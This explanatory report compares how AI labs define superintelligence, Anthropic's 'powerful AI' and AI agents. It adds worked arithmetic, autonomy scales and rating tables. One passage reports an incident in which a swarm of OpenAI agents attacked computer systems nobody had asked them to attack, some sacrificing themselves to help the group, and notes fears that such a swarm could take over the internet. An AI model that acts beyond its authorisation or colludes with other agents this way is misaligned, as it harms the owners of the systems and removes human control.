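The AI beats the unaided engineer in year 2 and the assisted engineer in year 3. The assisted engineer's score rises from 82 to 94, more slowly than the AI's own score, because she has less and less to add. By year 3, she wrongly dismisses more real faults than she finds by herself.

The result also depends on which AI the engineer is allowed to use. If she has only the previous year's model, the AI passes in year 2, by 85 to 82. This matters because frontier developers have stronger models in-house than those they sell. A new model could beat every outside expert using public tools, yet lose to the developer's own staff using the new model. OpenAI's definition does not specify which comparison counts.

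A researcher could measure what the human adds by randomly assigning similar tasks to the AI alone or to experts using the same AI. Both sides would need the same deadline and computing budget, and the graders should not know who did which task. The difference in average scores is what the human adds. This is feasible for finding faults in plans or reviewing contracts, where a task takes hours and graders can agree on the answers.

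Testing whether an AI outperforms people would be much harder for the jobs in Altman's December definition. Suppose companies run by an AI earned their shareholders 2 percentage points a year more than companies run by the best executives with AI assistance, while luck typically moved a single company's return by 30 points. Researchers would need about 1,800 company-years of data from each group to be reasonably confident that the difference was real. Presidents would also be hard to compare, because the United States has only one at a time and voters do not agree on what doing the job well means.

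It can also be unclear what counts as the AI working alone, since a person usually chooses the problem and often gives advice. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Alpöge guided Claude through the proof until, in his words, "Claude began to leave me in awe". The proof easily meets Altman's standard of September 2025, at least if 167 years of failure show that people could not have managed it alone. To meet the April definition, Claude would have to have done better without Alpöge, which a single collaboration cannot show.

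OpenAI's paper says the move to superintelligence is already under way. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper's evidence is that AI has progressed from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take them hours, and may soon manage projects that take months. The ability to do longer tasks is good evidence of progress, but it does not show whether a person working with the AI would still improve the result.

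### Meta's two uses of the word

Meta's best-known statement on superintelligence, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 30, 2025), is mainly about who should have it. Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence "is now in sight" and that everyone should have one "that helps you achieve your goals". He says it would also help people make things, have adventures and be better friends, and would know its user well, perhaps through smart glasses that pick up what the user sees and hears.

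Zuckerberg does not say whom a superintelligence would outperform, at which tasks, or by how much. A fairly ordinary assistant could help someone be a better friend by remembering birthdays. In the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, Goldman (2025) asks why the pitch felt "so underwhelming" when Meta was spending so much.

The letter is clearer about who should control superintelligence. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with others in the industry who, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work". Two countries could have the same AI model, with a ministry deciding everything it works on in the first and each citizen setting the goals of their own copy in the second. Only the second country would have personal superintelligence.

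However, a "personal" system may not belong to its user. Zuckerberg writes that Meta will have to be careful about what it releases as open source, meaning in a form that others can download and run themselves. If the model stays on Meta's servers, users can direct it only within limits that Meta sets, and Meta can change or withdraw it. The same could be true of the "personal AGI" that Altman and Pachocki promise everyone.

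If everyone had a superintelligence, it could help all of them with goals such as recovering from an illness, but much of its advantage would disappear for goals that depend on doing better than other people. For example, if two families want to buy the same house, two equally brilliant assistants cannot get it for both of them.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, set a far higher standard in his essay *Superintelligence is Arriving* (November 22, 2026). He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella). Unlike Zuckerberg, Wang specifies both a range of tasks and a margin. He compares it only with "humans", however, and may be describing an extreme kind of superintelligence rather than defining the term. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*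 (2026) summarises Wang as expecting systems that can surpass top humans in science, problem-solving and technology, a much lower standard.

"1000x smarter" has no obvious unit. An IQ score will not do, because someone with an IQ of 140 is not 1.4 times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Other measures give different results:

- **Speed.** A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does a 2,000-hour working year in two hours.
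- **Quantity.** A thousand copies of an expert-level model do the work of a thousand experts, if the work divides well. That falls far short of the tens of thousands in Google DeepMind's definition.
- **Errors.** A person who makes a mistake in one case out of ten has a thousand times as many errors as a system that makes one in 10,000. By successes, the system is only about 1.1 times as good.
- **Chess ratings.** A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one in the standard Elo system, so odds of a thousand to one take a lead of 1,200 points.

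Wang probably meant the number as a figure of speech for an enormous lead. Even so, "in every field" is a very demanding standard. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Wang's clearest sign that superintelligence was coming was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. The proof is strong evidence about mathematics and weaker evidence about fields such as medicine or management, where a computer cannot check each step.

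Meta's leaders have therefore used "superintelligence" both for something everyone should have and for something people might be unable to control. Both uses make sense if the personal version is much less capable than the one Wang fears. Wang still wanted a technology that gives "all humans" more agency, which is close to Zuckerberg's aim, and rejected a "handover" of society to AI. But neither statement specifies how capable a helpful personal system could become before people could no longer control it.

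### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft makes human control part of its definition. In his November 6, 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, defines humanist superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities" that "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". He thinks of these systems as focused on particular problems and usually on particular domains, with limits on what they may do and without a high degree of autonomy.

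Suleyman describes superintelligence as "incredibly advanced" without specifying whom it must outperform or by how much. Unusually, he deliberately keeps its range of tasks narrow. Bostrom's superintelligence exceeds people in virtually all domains, whereas Suleyman's could be limited to medicine or clean energy. Morris and colleagues would call such a system Superhuman Narrow AI.

The definition combines three kinds of limit. It limits the system to particular domains, which testers can check by giving it other work. It also limits the system's autonomy, and testers can observe whether the system stops for approval or carries on. The
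requirement to serve people differs from these because it concerns the system's purpose and the effects of using it.

Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence requires a system to serve humanity, so only one of two systems with the same abilities may qualify. Suppose a hospital uses a system that designs new medicines better than any chemist, and thieves use a stolen copy to design poisons. Only the hospital's system meets the definition, though a measure of capability should rate both the same. A government worried about poisons needs a term that also covers the stolen copy.

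The word "always" adds another difficulty, because no test can show that a system will serve people in every future situation, and the system may behave differently under a new owner or after further training. A humanist superintelligence serves humanity by definition, but the definition doesn't make any actual system safe. Engineers still have to find out whether the system they have built meets it.

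Some arguments support including the condition. Following a person's intentions is partly a skill, so an assistant that misunderstands what its user wants is less capable. A company may also reasonably include values when it describes what it intends to build, just as a hospital can ask for a "safe drug" without being confused about what a drug is. Suleyman's essay is largely a statement of intent, and Windows Central reports that he was ready to end Microsoft's AI efforts if they proved a threat to humanity.

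Those arguments justify "humanist" as a goal, but not as part of a capability measure. A tester could assess separately what the system can do and whether people can keep it working for their benefit. Control matters more as systems become more capable, and a definition that combines capability and control makes it easy to miss a system that is highly capable and badly controlled.

### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

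Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, also has a value condition in its name. It had raised a billion dollars by autumn 2024, according to *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024). In its founding statement of June 2024, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but does not define "safe" or "superintelligence" or specify a comparison group, task range or margin.

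In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described the goal as a system resembling a superintelligent 15-year-old, which would know little about most jobs at first but could learn any of them very quickly. Copies of it could learn different jobs and then pool what they had learned. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is the efficient acquisition of skill.

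Sutskever's learner would fail Altman's December test on its first day because it would not yet know how to run a company, but it might pass some months later. It would be superintelligent from the start under a definition based on learning, but only once it had learned enough on the job to pass under one based on performance. The difference matters for safety testing because a test on the day of release would miss most of what the system could later do.

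Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. That aim does not define superintelligence, but Musk has defined it in talks. In June 2025 he described digital superintelligence as a system smarter than any human at anything. At Davos in January 2026 he forecast AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2027 at the latest, and AI smarter than all of humanity collectively by about 2030 or 2031. He did not specify how much smarter AI would be at either stage.

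"Any human at anything" covers every task and compares the AI with the best person at each one. It has the same two weaknesses as Good's definition. It is impossible to meet if taken literally, and it doesn't compare the AI with groups of people.

The second stage includes groups, but "all of humanity collectively" is ambiguous. Eight billion people do not work together on one problem, and most could contribute little to a question in particle physics. If the phrase means the best that humanity can achieve in practice, the comparison is with existing laboratories, companies and governments. Those organisations already use AI, so Musk would have to specify whether the comparison includes their use of it.

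## Anthropic's term "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" for the systems he expects. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he objects that "AGI" is imprecise and has collected "sci-fi baggage and hype", and he offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another alternative. He thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

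Arena Magazine replied that hardly anyone outside the AI community carries that baggage, and that Amodei's definition will sound like science fiction to everyone else. That may be true, but Amodei did more than most of his rivals to be precise. He wrote a list, while they usually offer a sentence or two.

### The list of properties

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, is an AI model with these properties:

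1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. It has every interface open to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access.
3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
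4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

He summarises all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

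There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, so "Nobel Prize winner" must stand for a top expert in any field. The second property sets a higher standard than the first, because Amodei adds that the system does everything the interfaces allow, including directing people and ordering materials, more skillfully than the most capable humans in the world. A system that was a brilliant biologist but managed a laboratory only as well as an ordinary manager would have the first property but not the second.

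Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" combines superhuman skill with general-purpose agency, which researchers such as Morris and colleagues usually treat separately. A system can easily have one without the other. A theorem-prover that cannot run a shop has exceptional skill in one field but little practical agency, while an office agent might reliably process invoices unsupervised for a week without being exceptional at anything.

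Amodei needs both because the essay is about what AI could accomplish. He expects the largest gains in biology to come from a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has them carried out, and much smaller gains from software that analyses data people give it. The drawback is that a system must have every property on the list to count as powerful AI, so the term doesn't distinguish a system that lacks one minor property from one that lacks nearly all of them.

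### Removing one property at a time

Without the expertise, powerful AI would be a huge, fast workforce of ordinary ability. It could still take over a lot of office work, but there would be little reason to expect it to cure diseases.

A system without the interfaces could only exchange text with people. It could prove theorems and design experiments, but it would need a person to carry out any action in the world.

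Losing the ability to work alone for long periods would do even more damage, because so many copies would need supervision. Suppose each copy needs a new instruction after doing the work a human does in an hour. At ten times human speed, it needs one every six minutes. A supervisor who takes a minute over each instruction can keep six copies busy, so a million copies need about 167,000 supervisors at any moment. At a hundred times human speed, each copy needs an instruction every 36 seconds, so there would have to be more supervisors than copies.

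The fourth property, control of physical tools, matters least as a separate item because the second already provides most of what it adds. A system with email and a budget could order experiments from a contract laboratory.

Amodei's description of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" depends on running many copies. A single copy working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do 10 to 100 years of one genius's thinking in a year. The requirement for millions of copies also limits the price of each copy, although cost is not on Amodei's list. If the computers cost $20 billion a year and run a million copies, each copy costs $20,000 a year. If each copy cost $5,000 an hour, a million copies running continuously would cost about $44 trillion a year, more than the annual output of the United States.

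The number of copies that can run depends on the available computing hardware as well as on the model. A stolen model running on only a few chips would not be powerful AI by this definition, even though each copy would be as intelligent as the original.

A million geniuses would still deserve to be called a country even if they worked at human speed. Ten million copies at human speed can replace a million at ten times human speed when the work divides easily, but not when each step depends on the result of the last.

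### How the country grew in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Amodei repeats the definition almost word for word. He then asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027, each "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. This is a higher standard than the 2024 list, which requires no particular margin over a Nobel Prize winner and includes no comparison with statesmen, whose work depends heavily on persuasion and judgement.

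In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei doubled the population of geniuses to 100 million and assigned ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Both totals are illustrations rather than forecasts. He did forecast that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with added computing power for "only a year or two longer", as it had for a decade.

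| Essay | Number | Ability of each | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Millions of copies | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | 10 to 100 times human speed |
| January 2026 | 50 million | Much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist | "Hundreds of times faster", but ten actions for each human one |
| June 2026 | 100 million | Genius | Not part of the example |

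The January essay lists five dangers: the geniuses might have hostile goals, individuals might use them to cause mass destruction, a ruler or company might use them to seize power, they might disrupt the economy, and rapid change might destabilise society. These dangers require different properties, so some could arise well before a system meets the full definition. Amodei fears that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. That would take expertise and weeks of patient advice, which one copy working at human speed could provide. Mass unemployment would take many copies that can work alone, but it could begin when they are merely competent. A seizure of power by force would use nearly every property on the list.

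The autumn essays put more weight on AI that improves AI. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei expected powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but thought the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine". By September 2026, AI's growing ability to build its successors was central to his argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), as his first reason for slowing development. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier one concerned how much faster science would move and the later one concerned whether people could keep control of the systems.

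His second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The 2024 list had presented collaboration among copies as a strength.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He also mentioned a world in which many actors "can build powerful AI". Because the term consists of two ordinary words, a reader cannot easily tell whether he meant the system defined in 2024 or just AI that is powerful.

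### Copies times speed

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives how much thinking they can do together. A million copies match ten million people at ten times human speed, and 100 million at 100 times. The country described in January has 50 million geniuses who each take ten actions for every one a human takes, so it matches 500 million people, more than the population of the European Union. If its members thought 300 times faster than people, they would match 15 billion, nearly twice the world's population.

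By this measure, powerful AI easily passes Google DeepMind's test for superintelligence. The smaller group of experts does 200,000 person-years of work in its ten years. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the same amount in about a week, if the work could be divided perfectly and there were no delays.

How much faster an AI system is than a person depends partly on how many attempts it needs. Amodei based his range of 10 to 100 times human speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs twelve and a half minutes for a 500-word page, so the AI is about 37 times faster. If it needs four drafts to match the person's first, it is only about nine times faster.

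Most major projects also involve waiting. Amodei uses an idea from economics to argue that more intelligence helps a project little when something else is in short supply, just as more pilots help an air force little when it has run out of planes. He lists several other limits, including data, the speed of the physical world, and people's willingness to change laws and habits.

In medicine, for example, Amodei puts the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the regulatory process at seven to eight years. Suppose a drug takes people two and a half years of research, all of it thinking, and then seven and a half years of trials and approval, for a total of ten years. Thinking ten times faster would cut the total to 7.75 years, and thinking a hundred times faster would cut it to about 7.5. The second tenfold increase in speed saves less than three months.

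More copies do not shorten this wait either, though more drugs can wait at once. If regulators can assess 100 candidates a year and the copies submit 1,000, the queue grows by 900 every year. Money is another limit. If a human biologist uses $50,000 of laboratory materials a year, a copy that runs experiments ten times as fast uses $500,000, and a million such copies need $500 billion. With less money, many of the copies would have no materials for experiments.

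Amodei accepts these limits but expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. Drugs that work better need smaller trials, and simulation might replace some animal experiments. If trials and approval took three years instead of seven and a half, the drug in the example would arrive in about three years, less than a third of the original time. Regulators would have to accept the new methods, so Amodei wants them to start setting standards for such evidence now. Otherwise, he warns, AI could "jam or overload" the system.

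### Is it superintelligence?

Some critics think Amodei's country of geniuses falls short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Each member may be only a little better than the best human, which would make the country a very large team rather than a new kind of mind. The critics also see no reason for progress to pause at that level for the five to ten years that *Machines of Loving Grace* covers, especially when the geniuses could work on improving AI. And they think a superintelligence would find ways around the slow experiments that Amodei treats as lasting obstacles.

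The first objection leaves out two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective. A country of geniuses that think at ten times human speed would probably qualify as both. It might not qualify as the third form, quality superintelligence, because the 2024 definition does not specify how much smarter than a Nobel Prize winner each copy has to be. Amodei himself wrote in the January essay of everyone having a "superintelligent genius in their pocket".

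Bostrom's definition also doesn't require a superintelligence to change the world quickly, so two people can agree that a system is superintelligent and disagree about how soon it will cure cancer.

The remaining disagreement is about how much a mind far beyond genius could do with the same evidence. Amodei points to particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

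Another of his examples supports the critics. CRISPR, now a tool for editing genes, is naturally part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s, but according to Amodei it took them another 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it. He concludes that more talented researchers could make discoveries of this kind at least ten times as fast. If people can overlook such a discovery for 25 years, existing data may hold many others that a much better mind would notice. But CRISPR is a success chosen with hindsight, so it doesn't show how many equally promising ideas would have failed. Physics and biology may simply differ in how much they could still gain from better thinking.

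### Anthropic's policies and its securities filing

Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House use the term slightly differently. They describe powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, so a system that only equalled them would qualify. The recommendations keep the conditions on interfaces, long tasks and control of equipment, but include none on the number of copies or speed, so a single very able system could meet this definition.

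Anthropic relies on narrower measures than "powerful AI" when it proposes rules. Its safety policy has thresholds for particular abilities, such as accelerating AI research. The law it proposed in June 2026, as Amodei describes it, would require outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A computing threshold is more practical than waiting for powerful AI, because a regulator can measure computing far more easily than it can decide whether a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. It also covers models that are dangerous in one field and unremarkable in the rest.

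Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, gives investors a different description. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning about systems that become "more autonomous" and act "with less human oversight". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings treat autonomy and danger as matters of degree, whereas Amodei's definition sets a threshold. Describing them by degree suits a securities filing because a company has to warn investors about the products it already sells as well as those it hopes to build.

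Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI. The article also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei's list of properties does not mention building better AI, although a system with all of them could presumably do it.

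## What makes an AI system an agent

Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" requires an AI to finish tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, which makes such a system an agent as well as an expert. Developers also use the word "agent" for much less capable products, and AI textbooks use it for almost anything that reacts to its surroundings.

### From thermostats to degrees of agency

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a leading AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce an effect. This definition covers people, who have eyes and hands, and programs that read keystrokes and write files. It also covers a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from David Poole and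 Alan Mackworth's textbook, uses the thermostat as an example of an agent. It describes the thermostat as preferring a pleasant room, but adds that an agent's preferences are often its designer's.

Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour with an agent function, in effect a table that lists the agent's action for every possible history of observations. A simple thermostat's table needs two lines: heating on below 19 degrees, and heating off at 19 or above. Nobody could write out the table for a program that edits software, because its next action may depend on every file and error message it has read.

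The definition is deliberately broad. Russell and Norvig offer it as a tool for analysing systems and say it does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would explain little about calculators. A broad definition is useful in a textbook because it covers robots, game-playing programs and other software in one framework, but a customer who wants to know whether a product will spend money without asking needs a narrower one.

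Later writers therefore ask how much of an agent a system is. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, saw no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4. They used the word "agenticness" for how far a system can reach difficult goals in complicated surroundings, adapting as it goes and with little oversight. It has four components:

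- goal complexity, meaning how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve
- environmental complexity, which is greater for a system that plays every board game than for one that plays only chess
- adaptability, meaning how well the system copes with the unexpected
- independent execution, meaning how reliably it works with little human help

A system can be strong on one component and weak on another. Russell and Norvig give the example of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside before pulling it in. If someone moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. The wasp executes its plan independently but has almost no adaptability.

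*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a slightly different set of properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each graded from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with limited influence gets 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts on the physical world directly. A system with full control of a physical environment gets 5.

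Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from generality, but one component of their agenticness, goal complexity, includes the range of goals a system can pursue, so it partly measures generality. Scoring generality separately is clearer, because a system can be agentic without being general. A self-driving car, for example, pursues a difficult goal in a complex environment with little help, but it can only drive. One of the five dimensions in *Defining AI Agents* is temporal coherence, or how consistent a system's memory and intentions remain over time, which matters most for agents that work for days.

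### A thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot and a coding agent

The chess engine's ratings in the table are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the Go program AlphaGo. The ratings for the chatbot that answers once are those they gave ChatGPT-3.5, and the coding agent's are those they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. The thermostat is rated here using the same criteria.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
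|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbot that answers once | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The coding agent has the highest or joint-highest score in every column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current coding agent would probably score higher for autonomy.

The thermostat gets the same efficacy rating as the coding agent because heating a room is a physical effect. Its autonomy is hard to rate because it arguably fits both ends of the scale, where 1 is a system that automates a single task and 5 is a system that performs all its tasks without oversight.

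The efficacy scale has no category that fits the coding agent. It recognises only simulated, physical and "mediated" environments, where "mediated" means that people carry out what the system suggests. An agent that deletes a company's customer database acts directly on a real system, without a human intermediary and without moving a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude mainly in the mediated category, but note that it can act more directly through software. Live computer systems probably deserve their own category, rated close to the physical world, since some deletions are permanent.

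Shavit and colleagues provide no numerical scale, so ratings on their components are a matter of judgement. These seem reasonable:

| System | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | Independent execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | Very low | None | High |
| Chess engine | Hard but narrow | Low | High, within chess | High during a game |
| Chatbot that answers once | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low |
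| Coding agent | High | High | High | Moderate to high |

A chatbot scores low on independent execution because it stops after one reply, and the user has to do whatever comes next. A chess engine plays better than any human but is much less of an agent than a coding program that makes frequent mistakes.

Anyone compiling a list of agents still needs a cutoff. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included only systems that do most of their work independently, handle loosely specified tasks, and have write access to a computer, so that they can change things as well as read them. A system also had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. A tool call is a structured request by a model to run an outside program, such as a search, whose result comes back to the model. Of the four systems in the tables, only the coding agent would meet all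 these criteria. The threshold of three calls is arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a system meets it.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows by who chooses the steps. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in code and the model does the work within each step, while in an agent the model decides what to do next and which tools to use.

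Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund. In a workflow, the code follows a fixed order. It has a model classify the message, looks up the order, and has a model draft a reply. An agent receives the message, a set of tools and an instruction to resolve the complaint. It might look up the order, find that the parcel went to an old address, check the courier's records and offer a replacement instead. After each tool call, it reads the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes, needs a person's help or reaches a preset limit.

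A workflow is easier to predict, because a manager can read the steps in advance. An agent is more useful when nobody can predict how many steps a problem will take, but it costs more to run and its errors can compound. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and no mistake can be repaired, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes do better. Anthropic advised using the simplest design that works, often a single call to a model.

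Anthropic classes the "orchestrator-workers" pattern as a workflow, but it is a borderline case. A central model splits up a task, gives the parts to other models and combines their results. If a programmer asks for a change in how an application stores dates, the central model might decide that 14 files need editing and write instructions for each. The code fixes the sequence of splitting, delegating and combining, but the central model decides what work to delegate.

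A sensible test is whether the model can change course after seeing a result. Suppose a system is editing a set of files, and the ninth file shows that the whole plan was wrong. The system is behaving as an agent if its central model can discard the plan and make another, but it is a workflow if the code combines the edits regardless. A programmer could add the ability to replan with one extra loop, so this distinction is a matter of degree.

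*Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's current definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This definition describes what the user gets, while Anthropic's describes how the system works internally, so a system can fit one and not the other. A refund workflow that never needs a person's help fits OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. A coding agent that needs approval for every command fits Anthropic's, but it hardly works independently.

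Anthropic does not always use its own distinction between workflows and agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which includes many workflows. The researchers were studying individual tool calls from customers' software and had limited ability to see how the customers had built it.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

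Two well-known scales of autonomy are easy to confuse because their levels have similar names. Morris and colleagues name each level after the AI's role, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the user's role.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI; a person does everything | No such level |
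| 1 | Tool: automates minor parts of a task the person controls | Operator: plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with the person as an equal | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Expert: leads, with guidance from the person | Approver: signs off important actions and removes obstacles |
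| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: can watch the agent or switch it off |

Morris and colleagues expect a level 5 system to know when to consult people. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, users can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. An assistant that worked alone for a week and then asked permission to make one large payment could therefore be at level 5 on the first scale but only level 4 on the second. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for their top level, while OpenAI's 2024 scale of progress towards AGI uses it for the third of five stages of capability.

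Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in another sense, to mean how much an agent relies on its own experience rather than its designer's knowledge. The sphex wasp lacks autonomy in this sense, even though nobody supervises it.

Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by imagining an agent that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at each of five levels of autonomy, using the same model and tools each time. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 2, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. At level 3, the agent leads but asks the user which topics to explore further. At level 4, it interrupts the user only for things like a password or approval of the report's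 format, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report.

A very capable system can therefore have little autonomy, for example if it must consult its user before every action. A weak system can also have a lot of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously in the background and processes many sums without supervision, though its only tool is a calculator.

How autonomously Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works can depend on the user. Anthropic found that people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they were still paying attention. The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and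 January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the increase was steady and did not jump with each new model, Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause.

A developer can also change an agent's autonomy through a setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would replace the user's approval by default on several subscription plans, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. This makes Claude Code more autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, which depends on how far an agent operates without its user. Yet Anthropic reports that in its tests the new mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, so an agent can gain autonomy while facing tighter limits on its actions.

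Measuring autonomy separately from capability is harder than defining it separately. Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of tasks with no human help, then adding help in stages until it reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. But one agent might need help because its developer designed it to ask, and another because it can't do the tasks alone. The test would give both the same level, although only the first has low autonomy by design.

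### Does superintelligence have to be an agent?

Suppose a system answers any question better than the best human experts but does nothing else. It cannot browse the web, send a message or run a program, and it is idle until someone asks it something.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, so a lack of it would not stop them from calling this system superintelligent. Bostrom's definition does not require a system to act on its own either. Much intellectual work produces something that can be written down, such as a proof, a diagnosis or the design of a bridge. If a system's answers are far better than anyone else's, it seems odd to call it less intelligent because a person has to carry them out.

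Other definitions are harder for such a system to meet. Altman's December 2025 definition requires a superintelligence to be better than any person at running a major company, which involves thousands of decisions, each depending on how the previous ones turned out. Someone could describe every new development to the system and follow its advice, but that person would then serve as its sensors and actuators. Poole and Mackworth count an advisory system as an agent even when people supply all its observations and carry out all its actions.

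Relying on a person to carry out the steps would also be slow. If a project takes 10,000 steps and a person needs a minute to do each one and report back, the human part alone takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A system that could do each step itself in a second would finish in under three hours. A system that relies on a person might therefore fail a definition with a time limit, even if it were as good at deciding what to do as a system that passes.

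A more serious objection is that the best answers may depend on taking actions. Shavit and colleagues point out that a model that can browse the internet on its own, revising its searches as it learns more, may answer much more accurately than one that cannot. Russell and Norvig also treat gathering information as part of acting rationally, as when a pedestrian looks before crossing the road. A system cannot work out the result of an experiment by reasoning alone if the available evidence does not settle it. If it asks a scientist to run the experiment, it is still choosing actions in pursuit of a goal, but through the scientist.

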